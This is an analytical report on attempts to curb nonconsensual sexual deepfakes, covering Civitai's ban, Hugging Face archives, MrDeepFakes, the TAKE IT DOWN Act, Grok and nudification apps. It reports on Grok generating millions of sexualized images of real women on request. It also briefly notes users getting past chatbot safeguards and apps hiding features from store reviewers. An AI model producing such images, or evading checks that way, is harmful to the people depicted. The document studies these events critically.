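When Civitai first mentioned pressure from its payment processor, several users started a Discord project to archive the site's models. The project had over 100 members by late May, but Civitai cut off access to many models sooner than they expected. Maiberg quotes one archivist who wrote that they could not back up "many thousands" of them. On a Telegram channel for NCII, members urged each other to save what they could and complained that models had already gone. One prolific maker there said the removal had affected him badly.

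However, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that by July the archivists had uploaded more than 5,000 likeness models to Hugging Face. Some shared a program that copied models there in batches. They gave the files meaningless names so that searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would find nothing, and ran an index on another website for finding the right file.

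404 Media found these copies by checking the index against a list of deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic, who had recorded at least 50,000 deletions. That is well above the previous winter's totals, but the site was growing fast. Users had added almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models in December 2024, and another five months at that rate would have brought the total to about 46,000.

If these figures are right, about a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face by July. The rest may have survived too, because creators still had their own files and the archivists may have put copies elsewhere. The archivists probably saved the most popular models first, so that tenth could have met much more than a tenth of the demand. Cui and colleagues found that every deleted model in their sample was still available, but they drew the sample from an archive site, so the finding doesn't cover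 models that nobody saved.

Users could also move to Tensor.Art, a similar site with a feature for importing models from Civitai. In July, Tensor.Art went further than Civitai had. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that it "temporarily" restricted both pornography and models of celebrities, and switched off the import feature. In an announcement quoted by 404 Media (2025), Tensor.Art told users that the dispute over real people on Civitai had spread to its site through that feature, and that credit card organizations had imposed requirements.

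Tensor.Art's experience suggests that pressure from payment companies can still affect users who move to another commercial site, as long as that site also takes cards. The pressure had less effect on the archive, where volunteers were copying the files for free and Hugging Face, a company worth over $4.5 billion, presumably earned little from hosting them.

### What users did next

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a community after the ban. The researchers collected 282,154 comments, posted between 9 June and 21 November 2025, from a long-running series of 4chan threads whose users make and share NCII. They labelled 400 comments by hand according to purpose, such as asking for a picture or explaining a technique, and trained software to label the rest. They did not look at any images.

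Medeiros and colleagues tested the software with the F1 score, which equals 1 for perfect labelling and falls when software misses correct labels or adds wrong ones. It scored 0.92 at spotting mentions of models, adapters and other resources, but only 0.68 at identifying a comment's purpose.

Mentions of resources rose briefly in July and August 2025. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that people who had lost Civitai were now sharing material on 4chan. That is plausible, but the data start 18 days after the ban, so there is no pre-ban level for comparison, and the first eight days of June are missing. Tensor.Art's restrictions also came in July and may have contributed. A comment from that month is more direct evidence that members were replacing some, but not all, of what they had lost. Its writer said that members had needed to make new, private adapters since Civitai's ban, and that he still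 couldn't find any for two celebrities he wanted.

Of 17,702 requests that forum members made for images, Medeiros and colleagues counted only 62 (0.4%) as fulfilled. The true rate is probably higher, because they counted a request only if someone answered it directly with an image or a resource. They would have missed any picture that a maker posted later in the thread or sent privately. Members shared generated material in over 111,000 comments, but most people who asked for a particular image apparently got no useful reply.

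Some of them learned to make their own. Only 1.3% of comments taught something, by sharing a guide or solving a technical problem. To see whether these comments mattered, Medeiros and colleagues followed the 391 members who used a name. Of these, 172 posted generated images, and 71 of those had first appeared in another role, usually joining in the discussion. Before posting their first image, 40 of the 71 (56%) had interacted with someone who taught. One member asked for a guide to training adapters, received a saved copy, thanked the sender, and later posted a first picture.

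Medeiros and colleagues therefore suggest targeting the people who teach. This makes sense because one good explanation can help many people become creators. But their study doesn't show that the teaching made the difference. They don't report how many members had similar help and never made anything, so we can't tell whether 56% is unusually high. People who are keen to learn also ask more questions, and some would have found a tutorial elsewhere.

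It is also unclear how many skilled members there are. More than 95% of the comments are anonymous, including 90% of those that taught something. The 1.3% figure is a share of comments, which could have come from a handful of experts or from two or three thousand members who each helped once or twice. Among named members, the ten who drew the most replies and reactions wrote 66% of the comments, and 3.7% of what they wrote was teaching, compared with 0.5% for the others. But people who choose a name on an anonymous forum may want recognition more than most, so they may not be representative.

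The forum's guides are another reason it may depend less on a few people. Members linked to the same guides at the start of each new thread. The guides included instructions, as well as links to 156 adapters depicting 141 famous women. People can still learn from a guide after its author has left, and anyone with a saved copy can repost it. But many of the guides had disappeared by the time Medeiros and colleagues finished their paper, and written instructions go out of date when people adopt a new base model. Losing its experts might therefore have little effect on such a forum at first, but more after a year or two.

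People who could neither get a picture nor learn to make one could turn to a nudification app. Medeiros and colleagues also searched 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums and found 3,683 that mentioned these apps. Two-thirds of those contained a referral link, which could earn the poster free credits. The 4chan members viewed the apps less favorably than shared adapters. Thirty percent of their reactions to links to the apps were negative, while almost 90% of reactions to shared adapters were positive.

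### Hugging Face's removals and the 2026 audit

Hugging Face's written rules were stricter than Civitai's had been. Hawkins and colleagues quote a rule against publishing content without the consent of the people it represents. They found just under 200 likeness models on Hugging Face in December 2024, not counting rarely used ones, and conclude that all of them probably broke the rule. 404 Media read the policy more narrowly, as a ban on nonconsensual sexual content that did not explicitly cover likeness models. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions.

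A week after 404 Media's report, the models were still online. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes dozens whose file names made their sexual purpose plain. These models would break the policy on either reading. Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links, and the company removed only some of the models. It did not ban the few users who had uploaded much of the collection. A spokeswoman said its staff were always working to identify such content and invited people to report it.

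The following summer, AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined Spaces, another part of Hugging Face. Spaces are free demonstrations that let visitors run a model in their web browser using computing power supplied by Hugging Face. They require no download, graphics card or technical skill. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports three tests of Spaces.

First, they took up to 100 of the most popular Spaces for each of 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% showed evidence of a filter on their output, and none checked what users submitted. Second, they asked nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated photo, using one plain request for each, and seven did so.

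For the third test, they set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualize a person in an uploaded photo. Women made up 95% of these targets. In 6.7% of the sexual requests the target was a child, so a working tool would have produced child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

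Bouchaud and Semenzin regard the 73% as a low estimate for such tools, because nothing about their Spaces advertised sexual use. But it could also be too high, since they recorded no information about users, and a few people who kept rewording a failed request could account for many entries. They also relied on an AI model to classify the requests, checking only some by hand, and couldn't tell how many of the people in the photos were real. Even if the true share were half as large, more than a third of the requests would be sexual.

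The 3% is the share of Spaces whose creators had written a filter into their code, and it would not include any checks Hugging Face ran separately. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* mistakes it for the rate at which the company enforces its policy. The article also gives the usual defence of Hugging Face, that a repository neither builds these tools nor sells them for this purpose, and that blaming it would mean blaming GitHub and every cloud provider too. This defence works better for stored files than for Spaces, because Hugging Face runs the Spaces on its own computers and can switch them off. Two days after the audit appeared, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to ask the company what review a Space had to pass before the public could use it.

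The audit did not cover the models that users had copied from Civitai, but its findings suggest that Civitai's ban could do little for the ordinary women whose photos people were uploading to Spaces. An image-editing model needs only one photo of the target and no likeness model. Civitai's collection also consisted largely of models of actors, musicians and influencers, whereas recognizable people appeared in just 3.6% of the requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded.

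### Access, cost and visibility

The ban's clearest effect was on visibility. Civitai had displayed likeness models alongside everything else, with tags, download counts and a leaderboard for makers of celebrity models. Someone looking for a watercolour style could find a model of an actress and download it with a click. After the ban, people had to know that an archive existed and where to look. This probably put off casual users, but it also hid the models from the people they depicted. On Civitai, a woman could search for her own name and ask the site to remove a model. Hugging Face relied heavily on reports, but she had little chance of finding the same model there under a meaningless name.

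Likeness models had been free to download and remained free in the archive, so the cost barely changed. Getting a model that the archivists had missed took more time and skill than before. Someone who had a powerful graphics card and knew the technique could quickly train a replacement. Others had to find a willing expert, learn the technique or pay for an app.

The ban probably reduced access to existing models of famous people least, and it may have reduced access to new ones more. As with Stable Diffusion 2, each new family of base models requires new adapters. Civitai's users had made these quickly for the base model Flux, which came out in August 2024. By December, 44% of the Flux adapters on the site depicted real people. An archive preserves the old adapters, but without a large public host, creators have to share new ones in smaller groups, and several creators may end up training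 adapters of the same celebrity. If so, the ban's effect should grow as the archived models age, unless single-photo tools make likeness models unnecessary first.

Maiberg predicted in May 2025 that the ban was unlikely to slow makers down for long, and he was probably right about the determined ones. Nobody has measured whether people made less NCII overall. Researchers could compare how many images people posted in the same forums in the months before and after 22 May, if they can find a forum whose archive goes back far enough.

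## The closure of MrDeepFakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025

Civitai's ban on models of real people came shortly after two larger changes. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A week later MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that deepfake activity on three other sites then increased. It is less clear how much of the increase came from the Act or the closure.

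### What the Act prohibits and requires

President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) describes two parts of it, which took effect a year apart.

The criminal part of the Act applied immediately and covers both genuine intimate images and "digital forgeries", its term for deepfakes. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the defendant published a sexually explicit forgery of an identifiable person without that person's consent. They must also show that the image was not a matter of public concern and that the defendant intended or caused harm. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that 48 states had already passed some kind of law against intimate image abuse by 2023.

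The second part applies to websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for users' content, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). These platforms had until 19 May 2026 to comply. They must give people a way to report intimate images of themselves, and must remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can seek fines of up to $53,088 per violation.

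Both parts of the Act deal with publication and don't prohibit making a fake and keeping it, or writing the software. In the 4chan threads that Medeiros and colleagues studied, users knew that the Act held only platforms and sharers liable, and people who taught others or requested images carried on. The removal duty also depends on victims finding the images, which is hard when they are in a closed forum or under a false name.

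### How MrDeepFakes closed

On 5 May 2025, the operators of MrDeepFakes posted a notice on its homepage saying that a "critical service provider has terminated service permanently" and that they had lost data and could not continue. NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) reports that they also ruled out a relaunch and warned that any site claiming to be one would be fake.

The timing suggests that the House vote may have frightened the provider, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say nobody has confirmed a link. Journalists were also investigating the site, and Cole (2026), in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, writes that it shut down after an investigation by the broadcaster CBC, the magazine Der Spiegel and the research group Bellingcat that linked the site to a Canadian pharmacist. CBC's article must have come out after the site closed, because Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro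 cite it for the wording of the closure notice, but the reporters may have been asking questions before then.

A website can survive losing a provider. Another site in the study, a forum called Website A, has several copies at different addresses and keeps changing providers. MrDeepFakes could presumably have found a new provider too, if its operators had kept a usable backup and wanted to continue. At least one staff member had told users in 2024 that he would not mind quitting. The closure shows that losing a provider can close a large site whose operators are unprepared or tired of running it, but not that the same pressure would work on more determined operators.

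The criminal part of the Act took effect two weeks after the site closed, so prosecutors could not use it against the operators for what the site had already published. Users who had saved videos or guides from the site could still post them elsewhere. Nobody tracked where individual accounts went, so the evidence about displacement comes from activity on other sites.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

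Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used a method called synthetic control to estimate how many deepfake posts a site would have had without the closure or the Act. They based the estimate on other sections of the same site, which should be subject to the same holidays, outages and general growth. A simple count of posts before and after the closure would be misleading, because a site can grow for unrelated reasons.

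The software looks for a weighted mix of these sections that closely followed the deepfake section before the event:

expected posts = w₁ × (posts in section 1) + w₂ × (posts in section 2) + …

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose the best match is 60% of one section and 40% of another. If those sections receive 1,000 and 2,000 posts in a later week, the expected number of deepfake posts is 600 + 800 = 1,400. If the deepfake section receives 2,000, the gap is 600 posts.

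A gap can also arise by chance, so the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the event had concerned that one. For every section, they divided the average squared error after the event by the average squared error before it. A high ratio means that the mix matched the section much more closely before the event than after it. If the deepfake section has the highest ratio of 27 sections, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037, which is roughly how often a section picked at random would come first.

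They collected 48 weeks of data, from November 2024 to the end of September 2025, and used the date of the House vote as the event date. Because the closure came only a week later, they treated the two as one event and could not separate their effects.

Website A is a sexual forum with 2.7 million registered users and a section for deepfakes, mostly of celebrities and influencers. On Website B, users post sexual images and choose tags for them, including "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". The third site is 4chan, where the researchers read 1,000 opening posts from threads on a board for adult requests and judged that 86.1% asked for someone to make NCII. The targets were often girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

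### What the researchers found

The table gives the average weekly gap over the 23 weeks after the House vote. A "newly active" contributor is someone who hadn't posted in the previous two months. The researchers couldn't count contributors on 4chan because its users are anonymous.

| Section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
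| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

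The gains on Website A and 4chan are large. Website A's deepfake section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the whole study, and its gain equals about half of that. The 4chan board averaged roughly 10,000 posts a week, and its gain equals about a third. The gain on Website B is closer to a ninth of its average.

Website B's results are also mixed. Posts tagged "AI-generated" rose, but the researchers found no significant change in "Fakes" or "Celebrities". The "Fakes" tag is for pictures altered to look like someone else, so it is closer to NCII than "AI-generated", which can also cover invented people. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that users may have begun choosing different tags. The site had only recently introduced the "AI-generated" tag, so some of the rise may have come from people starting to use it.

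Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved deepfake activity to other sites rather than suppressing it. They also describe overall growth in demand. The data support the narrower finding that deepfake activity did not collapse on these three sites, but there is weaker evidence that the Act and the closure caused the increases.

### Whether the Act and the closure caused the rise

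Website A's deepfake section began to diverge from its comparison in mid-March, and the gap was obvious by mid-April, before the House had voted and while MrDeepFakes was still open. The researchers reran the analysis with a start date of 16 March, the deadline for websites to assess their risks under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap in posts barely changed, at 763 a week, but the ratio of error after the start date to error before it rose from 79 to 635. A break in March therefore fits the data much better than one at the end of April.

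Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one. Better software is another possible explanation. The comparison sections mostly contain ordinary pornography, so a new tool that made deepfakes easier to produce would increase posts in the deepfake section but have little effect on the others. The calculation would count that increase as an effect of the event.

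Website A's own totals suggest that its deepfake section was already growing fast. The study period accounts for 75,297 of the section's 104,418 all-time posts, or 72%. Unless the site had deleted much of its older material, most of the section's posts were less than a year old. A mix of long-established sections may be a poor guide to how such a new one would have grown.

The Act may also have affected the comparison sections. It covers real intimate images, and some sections of Website A carry material from paid accounts, which people may have posted without permission. If the law discouraged some of those posts, the expected number of deepfakes would be too low and the gap too large.

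An outage makes the effect on 4chan hard to isolate. The site was offline from 14 to 25 April, and the House voted on the Act three days after it returned. Posting on the request board and in its comparison recovered over the following weeks. The request board had been below its comparison before the outage, but it rose above it and stayed there. A backlog of requests might explain a few busy weeks but is unlikely to explain five months. The outage could still have changed which users came back and which boards they used. Civitai's ban on likeness models, announced during the recovery, may also have led people to ask others for pictures they could no longer make themselves.

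The p-value for 4chan is weak evidence too. With only ten boards to rank, the lowest possible value was 0.10, so the test could not have met the usual threshold of 0.05 however large the increase was. The researchers mark the result as significant because the request board ranked first, but a board chosen at random would rank first one time in ten.

### How much could have come from MrDeepFakes

A rough calculation suggests that migration from MrDeepFakes can't explain the whole rise. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro give the site's total as 48,734 posts. Spread over the seven years it was open, that is

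48,734 ÷ (7 × 52) ≈ 134 posts a week

Website A alone gained 737 a week, five and a half times as many. However, the 48,734 figure comes from Han and colleagues, who collected their data in late 2023, when MrDeepFakes was less than six years old. Averaging over that shorter period gives about 163 a week. The site was also quiet until 2021, but even if every post dated from 2021 or later, the average would be only about 325. MrDeepFakes may have grown busier in its last 18 months, for which there is no count.

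The two sites' posts also aren't equivalent. The MrDeepFakes total seems to consist mostly of uploaded videos, which could take many hours to make. A post on Website A may be one picture, a link, or a copy of a video that first appeared on MrDeepFakes. People could therefore have added many posts to Website A by reposting their saved collections, without making any new deepfakes.

The number of contributors gives a similar result. An extra 111 contributors a week for 23 weeks comes to about 2,560, while only 1,880 people had ever uploaded a video to MrDeepFakes by late 2023. Some of the 2,560 may be the same people returning after a two-month break, and others may have only watched videos on MrDeepFakes and begun posting after they moved. But migration could produce that number only if it were very complete, and some of the increase began before the site closed.

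The 4chan requests are even less likely to have come from people who moved there from MrDeepFakes. Most of them concerned private individuals, whereas MrDeepFakes users mainly posted videos of celebrities. Some people who had paid for videos on MrDeepFakes may have tried asking for free ones on 4chan, but the demand for fake nudes of coworkers probably came from elsewhere.

If most of the rise was growth that would have happened anyway, the study is weaker evidence that closing a site drives its users to others. It also can't show whether total posting fell, because the researchers measured three sites that users could move to but had no weekly figures for MrDeepFakes. If MrDeepFakes had been receiving 1,000 posts a week by April 2025, for example, a gain of 737 on Website A would not have replaced them all. The study also leaves out Telegram groups, smaller sites and private collections.

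### Enforcement since the study

The data end in September 2025, before anyone had been convicted under the Act and almost eight months before platforms had to start removing images. The study therefore covers a period when prosecutors had hardly begun to use the new criminal law. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of takedowns on any of the three sites.

The removal duty will also probably affect the sites differently. Website B seems to comply with removal requests and lists more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it will not carry. 4chan accepts requests under the Act, but its posts disappear within days, often before anyone could act on a complaint. By then other people may have saved the pictures. Website A offers no way to request removal and, as far as the researchers could tell, ignores any requests it receives.

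In the week before the duty began, the FTC wrote to remind 15 large companies of it, including Meta, Reddit, Discord and X. The FTC (2026) then opened a website where victims can report platforms that fail to act. Within days it also warned 12 companies running nudification services that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving people no way to request the removal of images. This is a limited requirement, since a company could add a removal form and continue to sell fake nudes. Medeiros and colleagues also see a risk of selective enforcement, because a single agency decides which platforms to pursue.

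The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who pleaded guilty in April 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* reports that he had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone. In September a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison, but 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that his crimes went well beyond publishing deepfakes. He had threatened his victims and posted sexual images of children from his community. Someone who posts a celebrity deepfake on a forum therefore can't infer much about their own risk from his prison term.

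Prosecutors have also used the Act against websites. In June 2026 American authorities seized two domain names that operators had used to publish hundreds of thousands of deepfake images and videos of famous women. It was the first such seizure under the Act, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared evidence with France. French police arrested someone in Nice and seized cryptocurrency.

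Three months later, Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 more domains under a 2023 New York law. The sites had published and sold sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, mostly women in public life. Sites similar to MrDeepFakes were thus still operating 16 months after it closed. Bragg told reporters that his office could act "as long as that website is accessible from Manhattan", which would cover a site like Website A even if its operators ignored every request.

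Seizing a domain takes away a site's address but doesn't delete the operators' files. In *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026), the Manhattan District Attorney's Office promises to keep monitoring in case the sites return under other names. If the person arrested in Nice helped run the two sites seized in June, that arrest may do more to keep them closed than the domain seizures.

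## Grok and the 2026 bans on nudification services

The seventh attempt targeted companies instead of communities. The best known was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok and also owned the social network X. The others sell nudification services, mostly under names few people would recognize.

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" that let people make adult images on Grok's own website. Grok also had a public account on X. A user could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to put the woman in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly under the original. Plain requests like this worked, so users didn't need a trick to get around a filter. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes how such requests increased through December.

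### Millions of images in nine days

On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and use of the tool rose sharply. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) cautiously estimated that 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to detect which of those were sexualized, and then checked a selection by hand.

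The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and judged about 65% of them sexualized, which would mean just over three million sexualized images in total. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, from which the group estimated more than 23,000 overall.

Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh followed the account for 24 hours and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. Conger and colleagues' figure of 1.8 million works out at a similar rate, about 8,300 an hour. The other leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour combined, according to TechSpot.

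These totals include images that fall outside the strict definition of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would include Musk's picture of himself. Most of the images also lacked the nudity that was normal on MrDeepFakes. But 95% of the messages to Grok that AI Forensics examined were replies to other people's posts, which suggests that few users were editing pictures of themselves. Victims and their followers could also see the results under the victims' own posts.

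### What xAI restricted

French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. Over the next two weeks, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, and California's attorney general opened their own, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and the European Commission told X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. In Brazil, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the data and consumer regulators worked with federal prosecutors on recommendations to stop the images.

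X responded on 8 January by limiting the Grok account's image generation to paying users. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, attributes the second change to the global backlash.

AI Forensics measured part of the effect. In its sample from the last week of December, 53% of Grok's images showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%. That is a share and not a volume, but the group also found that paying users had accounted for only 22% of the images before the first restriction. If those users went on making as many images as before, and nobody subscribed in order to continue, the number of images of people in minimal attire fell to roughly

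0.22 × (0.10 ÷ 0.53) ≈ 0.04

or 4% of its earlier level. Some people surely did subscribe, so the true figure may be higher. Even at two or three times that level, it would be a very large fall within a week. Much of it seems to have come before X announced the second restriction, so the company had probably begun blocking requests earlier.

Some of the remaining gaps depended on how requests were worded. Conger and colleagues found that after the change, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. More seriously, the restrictions applied only to Grok's account on X. Its app and website still made sexual images in private, including full nudity, and Euronews (2026) reported a week later that people were using them for this. AI Forensics looked at 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the great majority of the content showed nudity or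 sexual activity, some of it involving political figures.

Nobody has published a count of how many people moved from the public account to the private tools. The move would have been easy, since the same company ran both and some users had already formed groups. Ding and colleagues note that people used Telegram chats to help each other make NCII with Grok. AI Forensics points out that the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, covered X but not Grok's separate app and website. Regulators therefore had more power over X, where the images were visible, than over the app and website, where users could still make them.

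### What a central operator can do

xAI could act this quickly because every request went through servers that it controlled. It could refuse one type of request for all users overnight, or limit the tool to subscribers. It could also see what people were asking for. Runway had no such options when it deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2024, and people went on downloading copies.

An operator must also be willing to use this control. xAI could have blocked the requests in December, when they were already increasing. Instead, its owner publicized the feature, and on 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the platform's history, without mentioning the images. The company changed course after governments opened investigations and two countries cut off access.

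Stricter operators such as OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked, but Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that people can get around these blocks. Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED report that users had got both companies' chatbots to put women in bikinis. Still, an operator who learns of a successful trick can block it for everyone, which the developer of an open model can't do for copies people have already downloaded.

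### Nudification as a business

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that Apple and Google still offered Grok in their app stores when the estimates came out, although they had removed similar apps from other developers. The smaller developers belong to a trade that goes back to DeepNude. Their customers pay by monthly subscription or with "coins" that they exchange for images, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception.

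Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports more than 38 million visits worldwide to leading nudification sites in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU. A year earlier, Indicator had put the figure for ten of the largest sites at just over 10 million. Traffic may well have grown a great deal, but the two lists may not cover the same sites.

Income is harder to establish. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) identifies 135 apps that can undress people in photos or put them into sexual videos, with a combined 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. These totals cover all use of the apps, including use unrelated to nudity. The watchdog group's two earlier investigations in 2026 had found around 100 apps with about 480 million downloads and $120 million in revenue. The average app on the later list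 had more than eight times as many downloads, presumably because the group had searched for terms like "AI photo editor" and picked up some very popular general apps. Neither revenue total is a good estimate of what people spend on fake nudes.

### Pressure on Apple and Google

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued 16 nudification websites in 2024. In July 2026 he sent letters to Apple and Google, which distribute nudification apps. The letters demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Chiu accused both companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfakes because they hosted the apps, processed the payments and kept a share of the revenue. He gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply and threatened penalties of at least $25,000 per violation.

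Google said it had removed all five. Apple removed three and told the developers of four others to fix their apps or have them removed from the store. Both companies already had rules against such apps, so Chiu was asking them to enforce their own policies. He also wanted them to repeat their checks regularly to keep replacements from appearing.

Three months later the Tech Transparency Project tested the stores by setting up four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy, two with each company, and turning on parental controls for one of each pair. Staff searched for 14 terms, downloaded the first 15 results for each, and tried the apps on AI-generated photos of women. Every account, with or without parental controls, could download dozens of apps that worked.

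Apple and Google had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". The boy could still find the apps using innocent search terms, and both stores showed him advertisements for some of them. The parental controls failed because the stores based age ratings on developers' descriptions of their own apps. A developer who hides an app's sexual features from reviewers is unlikely to declare them when describing the app for its age rating.

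A Cornell and Georgetown study, also described by TechSpot, found the same difficulty with names. The researchers counted 420 face-swap apps in the stores and tested 155. About 70% of those tested let users put a face on a nude body with no technical safeguard, yet none advertised itself as a nudification app. Some of those developers may have neglected to add a filter. A store that wants to remove such apps has to test what each one does.

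Three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked Apple for comment, the company added a ban on apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" to its review guidelines and tightened its rule against hidden features. But apps that the stores had removed still worked on the test phones. Unlike DeepNude, whose buyers kept the program, these apps probably still depended on a developer's server, which a hosting company or a court could shut down.

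### Apps that changed after approval

Some developers designed their apps to pass inspection. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, summarizes an investigation by AI Forensics that WIRED reported on 2 November. People who installed one app directly from Google's store saw only tools for changing hairstyles and clothes. Those who arrived through certain ads on Meta's platforms could see different screens, loaded from a website, with tools for making sexual images. WIRED described another app that was presented as a pet portrait maker.

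AI Forensics followed shared settings on the related websites and found records of 444 connected apps, which may not all have been available at the same time. Google offered 27 of them and Apple offered 21 on 11 September 2026. AI Forensics also identified more than 84,000 advertisements since January that matched the network's pattern.

Apple said the apps had followed its rules when its staff reviewed them, and that the developers changed the web content afterwards. It removed 19 apps after WIRED supplied the web domains involved. Google had already removed most of those in its store. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and other items linked to the domains, and had barred 209 apps from advertising.

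Meta could have acted on some advertisers sooner, despite the developers' disguises. In September, Indicator counted at least 11,000 ads for nudification services on Meta's platforms that year, and at least 5,909 of them promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta.

The network shows that developers will go to some trouble to stay in the app stores and keep advertising. They would have little reason to if customers could find them just as easily elsewhere. Without the stores and advertisements, they would probably lose many casual users, including teenagers, although no one has measured how many of those users would go to a website instead.

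### What the EU prohibits

The TAKE IT DOWN Act deals with publishing images, while the EU's new rule applies to the tools that make them. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited anyone from putting two kinds of system on the EU market, bringing them into service or using them there. One makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The other makes child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Parliament voted on the change in June and it became law in July, so articles from earlier in the year may give a different starting date.

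Taken literally, the ban could cover almost any capable image generator. The law therefore exempts systems with adequate technical safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Köver explains that the law also covers general chatbots, so a company like xAI needs working safeguards even if it never advertises nudity. Without them, the prohibition applies to the part of the system that makes the banned images.

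Open models were a difficult case for the drafters. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, warned that holding developers liable for everything others did with their models would stifle open research and leave the market to a few large companies. Under the new rules, Köver writes, someone who deliberately alters an open model, such as by removing its safeguards, has made a new system and is liable for it. That seems fair to the original developer, but the authorities must then find whoever made the change, and that person may be anonymous.

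The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, however, Article 99 of the AI Act sets the limit at the lower of the two. A seller of fake nudes with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000, and even that could be hard to collect. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) write in *Targeted and Ignored* that most of the harm comes from small sites, many of them offshore.

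National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. Soares (2026) reported in June that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers they needed. By the time the ban began, Germany's authority had received more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act, while Austria had not yet named an authority, according to a press release from the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026).

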